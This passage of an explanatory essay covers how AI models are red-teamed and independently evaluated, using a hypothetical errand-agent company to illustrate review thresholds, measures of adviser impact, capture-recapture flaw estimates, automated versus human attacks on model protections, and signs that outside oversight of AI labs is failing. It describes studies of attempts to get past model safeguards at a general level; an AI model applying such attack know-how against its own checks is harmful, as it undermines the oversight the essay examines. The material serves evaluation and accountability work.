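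But thresholds can become outdated. The Code's chairs warned that the AI Act's threshold, which depends on the computing power used in training, might cover hundreds of models within a few years. The FRONTIER Act could instead miss dangerous models, because it would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If a small company learned to spend only $100 million training a model that could help with biological weapons, the bill would not require an audit.

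Secrecy can burden small developers too. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups complained that the White House had shared its testing framework only with the largest companies, which puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. The White House could publish the unclassified parts of the framework with few drawbacks.

Mandatory review of the largest developers is justified, but exempting small developers makes little sense when a model could help start an epidemic. Review before release is more important for open-weight models, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A government could require review of any model with this ability and pay for it when the developer is small.

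The errand company is far below all these thresholds, and its promise to investigate reports of theft within two days is voluntary, like the Accord. It can make the promise binding by including it in each customer's contract, with a fixed payment for every report it doesn't investigate in time.

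## Judging whether advisers made a difference

A year after the agent's release, the errand company's finance department asks what the advisers achieved. Complaints of theft by carers have fallen from 60 to 40 (invented figures). Carers may be stealing less, or customers may have given up on the complaint form, and the investigator can't point to a prevented theft to show which.

Counting the flaws that testers find doesn't help much in judging whether advisers made a difference. Mediocre testers who find a fifth of an AI agent's 100 flaws will report 20, and so will good testers who find half of 40. A higher count next year could therefore mean better testers or a worse product.

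The company can't phone every customer at once to confirm their trusted contact, so it could run an experiment by choosing at random whom to call first and comparing thefts in the two groups. Suppose carers rob one customer in 500 each year and the calls prevent half of these thefts. With 1,000 customers in each group, the company would expect two thefts among those not yet called and one among those called, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 50,000 in each group, it would expect 100 and 50, a clear difference, but it would have to leave 50,000 people unprotected for a year. The calls might also prompt families to check bank statements, so reported thefts could rise among the customers called while actual thefts fell.

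### Five measures and how they mislead

Most companies will have to rely on indirect measures. The best measure of what advisers add is the number of serious flaws they find that staff didn't know about. To make this count possible, employees write down every flaw they know of or suspect before the advisers start, and someone outside the team keeps the list. The count can still be distorted if staff write an entry as vague as "fraud" and later claim it covered everything the advisers found, or if advisers call every oddity serious.

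*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes checks that would help with the second problem. The paper evaluates attack software, but a company could apply the same checks to people. Experts audit a sample of findings for false alarms, and repeated trials show whether a flaw reappears. The paper also scores severity separately from novelty, which is sensible because a new flaw may be trivial. Even an accurate count of the investigator's findings can mislead, because it will fall towards zero if she teaches the engineers to spot these flaws themselves.

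The second measure is the share of findings that the company repairs. A repair should count only after a retest, because the errand company's engineers wrongly thought a week's delay had fixed the trusted-contact flaw. The share treats all flaws alike, so a company that fixes 38 small flaws but not the two that let carers steal will report 95%. A perfect score may mean that advisers have stopped raising problems the company would refuse to fix.

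Average time to repair can mislead because it leaves out unfinished repairs. If nine repairs took two days each and a tenth flaw is still open after a year, the average is still two days. The company should therefore also publish the age of its oldest open flaw. It should expect some good repairs to be slow, and avoid rewarding engineers for quick patches that a thief can get around.

To find out whether advice changed a decision, managers can write down their plan before reading the advice. They could cheat by writing down a reckless plan and then abandoning it. This method also misses advisers' influence on a design before any formal decision, and the value of correctly advising a company to go ahead.

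A case about the speed of AI research, rather than misuse, shows how hard it is to credit an adviser with a company's decisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that many conclusions in METR's accompanying study matched his own. Anthropic might therefore have made any later decision without METR's advice.

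The last measure compares later misuse with what the advisers foresaw. They give a dated list of expected misuse to an outside body, which opens it when a serious case occurs. The list shows whether the advisers foresaw the case, and if they did, the company has to explain what it did about the warning. Advisers who list every crime they can think of will seem to foresee everything, so they should rank their predictions and say who would do what. A prediction can also fail because the company followed good advice and prevented the misuse.

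### Estimating what nobody found

None of these measures estimates how many flaws remain undiscovered. A company can estimate this by using two teams of testers and a method called capture-recapture, which biologists use to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many in a second catch carry a mark.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in the errand agent and another finds 15, with 6 in common. The second team has found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all the flaws in the agent, then its 15 flaws are 30% of the total, and the total is 50:

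estimated total = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

Together the teams have found 29 different flaws (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 remain unseen.

This estimate is rough because it depends on the small number of flaws in common. With 4 in common the estimate would be 75, and with 8 it would be about 38. It also depends on someone's judgment about which findings match. Naming a friend as the trusted contact at sign-up and switching to a friend later could count as one flaw or two.

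The method assumes that the teams' results are independent, so that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than one it missed. This assumption fails if the teams share notes or if some flaws are easier for everyone to find. *STAR* (2024), a paper on organising red teams, warns that testers who explore freely may drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. Rewards for harms that are easy to identify can make this worse.

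Suppose the agent has 100 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard. The first team finds 12 easy flaws and 8 hard ones, and the second finds 9 easy and 6 hard. If chance alone determines which flaws of each kind they find, they will share on average 5.4 easy flaws (12 × 9 / 20) and 0.6 hard ones (8 × 6 / 80), or 6 in all. The company would see the same figures as before and estimate that 21 flaws were left, when the real number was 71.

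Teams with different specialities can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If a social worker and a security engineer each look only at what they know best, they may find only one flaw in common, and the formula would give a total of 300. When two teams are similar, the company should treat the estimate as a probable minimum. It should also keep the teams apart until it has made the estimate. The errand company, for example, could have its testers work separately for a week first.

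### Specialists, other testers and software

A company may have less reason to pay for experts if software finds more flaws than people do. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts to beat the protections in 30 challenges on a platform built by Dreadnode. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But only 5.2% of the attempts used automation, and the study did not assign people to either method. Those who automated may have been more skilled, or may have done so only once they had an idea of what worked.

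*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two more reasons for caution. Open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human average. Software can also make far more attempts than a person, so it may break a system sooner even if it succeeds less often per attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when a success rate is a valid measure of safety. For example, if 2% of attacks on the errand agent worked last year and 4% work this year, the agent may be weaker, or the testers may have written better attacks.

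*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites evidence that the best AI attackers did as well as experienced human testers. AI models have improved greatly since then, so AI attackers have probably improved relative to human testers. The paper also notes that automated methods find strange but effective inputs that people often miss, while people have invented some strategies that automated methods did not find and that worked on many models.

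These studies are about getting past a model's protections and don't compare a fraud investigator with an engineer, so they provide little evidence about the value of misuse experts. Software could have tried thousands of ways to persuade the errand agent to move money without ever entering a friend's name as the trusted contact, unless somebody had told it that this would help a thief. The studies do suggest that a company shouldn't pay misuse experts, such as social workers, to type variations of the same request.

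A company could run the missing comparison itself by giving three teams forty hours each with the same agent: engineers, people who have investigated thefts by carers, and engineers with attack software. Bank investigators would then rate the findings without knowing which team had made them. One trial would prove little in general, but the company could use the results to decide whom to hire next.

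### Red teaming as display

A company can announce that a hundred experts tested its product without saying what they found or what the company changed as a result. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* takes its subtitle from the term for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. Majumdar and colleagues say that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if a company has no process for tracking problems, fixing them and checking the fixes. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) adds that AI red teaming lacks a coherent theory. Without one, it is hard to tell how close testers have come to their goal of covering all the ways a system could cause harm.

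Defenders can point to practical results. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft had too many products to test entirely by hand, and that its software helped the red team find important weaknesses faster and cover more risks. This is Microsoft's account of its own team. Cases where outsiders reported a flaw and the company fixed it are better evidence, as OpenAI did within a day of CAISI's report. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* itself favours more outside testing, on a larger scale and with the public taking part.

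The critics are right about announcements that give only the number of testers, but they haven't shown that red teaming is useless when a company repairs and retests its product. Publicity can also do harm. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites a warning that people may share less about weaknesses if they treat a red-team exercise as an audit. An engineer who knows that marketing wants a clean result has a reason not to mention the part of the product that worries her. The errand company should therefore publish its repairs and unsolved problems, and not advertise the agent as "expert-tested".

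### What companies promise and what experts expect

Companies' written policies show how much of this work they have committed to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%.

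Amazon scored 10% on whether it would have outsiders look for kinds of risk it had not yet identified, and the other eleven companies scored zero. No company scored above 10% on using red-team findings to update its account of how harm could happen. All twelve scored zero on whether they promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

Some companies scored much higher on outside audits. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% and Anthropic 75%, although Anthropic's audits would check only whether it had followed its procedures. If a company asks outsiders to check its compliance but not to look for new threats, it may never learn that its plan leaves out the threat from dishonest carers.

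These scores measure only what companies promise in their policies. A company may do good work it hasn't written about, as with the scoring of the 2023 White House commitments. It may also promise an audit and then choose a poor auditor. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write G42's policy, which came third overall. The study scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. METR's later contract with Anthropic also gives METR a freedom to publish that none of the twelve policies promised.

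Many experts in an older survey expected outside review to work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks. Between 62% and 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, depending on the risk. Agreement was highest for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and lowest for damage to democracy. Between 63% and 83% agreed that having outsiders assess how companies test for dangerous abilities would help.

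The survey recorded experts' beliefs, not outcomes, and it was done before the embedded evaluators of 2026 had started work. It was also based on the assumption that the law would require these measures, companies would carry them out well, and competent regulators would oversee them. A voluntary arrangement may meet none of these conditions. Only six people, or 7.9% of the sample, worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what people inside companies expected. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence that independent review can reduce harm, because it measured actual pollution, though factory pollution is very different from AI misuse.

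### Can six people cover a laboratory?

In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell doubted that METR's team at Anthropic was large enough, saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that evaluators with the same access as employees also have as much to read, so they will spend most of their time keeping up and some documents will go unread. In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and he calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

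Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in December 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*), so six evaluators would be one for every 500 employees. A single question can also take a lot of work. In METR's separate study of Anthropic's research speed, a small team interviewed roughly 15 employees over 11 weeks, and its estimate of the speed-up still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). At 11 weeks per question, a team working on one at a time would answer four or five a year.

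Krell's argument is weaker for work that a company repeats many times. Suppose the errand company mishandles 5% of its complaints about carers. An evaluator who reads 60 files chosen at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of seeing at least one mishandled case, whether the company has 5,000 files or 500,000. Auditors who read whatever they reach first can't make this calculation. Random checks may also improve the files that nobody reads, because staff don't know which files the evaluator will read.

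Sampling is much worse at finding a problem that exists in only one place. A single software flag left Anthropic's biological filters off for about 50,000 contractors, and an evaluator could have read thousands of randomly chosen documents without finding it. To find such a problem, someone has to suspect it first, and the evaluator needs time to follow that suspicion through several systems.

Six people are enough to check particular promises and investigate a few questions well, but they can't vouch for a whole laboratory. A team of six working on misuse would also be limited more by expertise than by time, because its members couldn't know fraud, stalking, espionage, biology and every other relevant field. It would do better with two or three permanent members who knew the company, plus a budget to bring in specialists for a few weeks each.

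Krell would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable. This is easy to check, but a company could pass by adding ten more people from the same field. Evaluators should also publish a list of what they didn't examine. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped that access like METR's would become standard. He is right that six evaluators are much better than none, provided the company doesn't present their work as a complete inspection.

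### Signs of a failing arrangement

Outsiders can't see whether managers listen to their advisers, but they can look for signs of it in public documents. One sign is how a report deals with missing evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table showing which important evidence METR could discuss and which it could not because of Anthropic's redactions. Readers can't see the redacted evidence, but they know that it's missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.

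Criticism that recurs every year is another sign that advisers are not making a difference. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-driven research, partly because the report relied on a survey whose sample size, questions and framing METR considered inadequate. Anyone can check whether the next report addresses these objections.

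Readers can also see how a company's promises have changed if someone has kept the old versions. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's policy. The February 2025 version committed the company to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, the policy said only that xAI "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications.

The table lists these signs and several others. Each can have an innocent explanation, so an outsider should ask the company before drawing a conclusion.

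| Sign of failure | What an outsider can check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The company controls what evaluators say | Whether reports disclose redactions and their effect on the conclusions | There was nothing to redact |
| Advice changes nothing | Whether the same criticism appears in successive reports | The repair takes more than a year |
| Promises become weaker | Archived policies, especially where "will" has become "may" | The old promise was unworkable, and the company has explained why |
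| Advisers arrive too late | The dates of their tests and of the release | A late change to the product required a second test |
| Nobody knows the attackers | The advisers' published fields and past work | The company is protecting their identities, though it can still name their fields |
| The team can't keep up | The number of advisers and products, and the list of what nobody examined | Software has taken over routine tests |
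| The company has dropped its advisers | The announced closing date, and whether a final report appeared | The contract ended as planned and the report is late |
| The company ignored a warning | The dated list of predictions that an outside body holds | The company acted, but the safeguard failed |

In its second year, the errand company shows one of these signs. It releases a new version of the agent in March, but the evaluator's report on that version is dated April. The company explains that the evaluator was ill and that it had already promised the new version to a hospital. That may well be true, and a reader can check the following year whether the report is late again.
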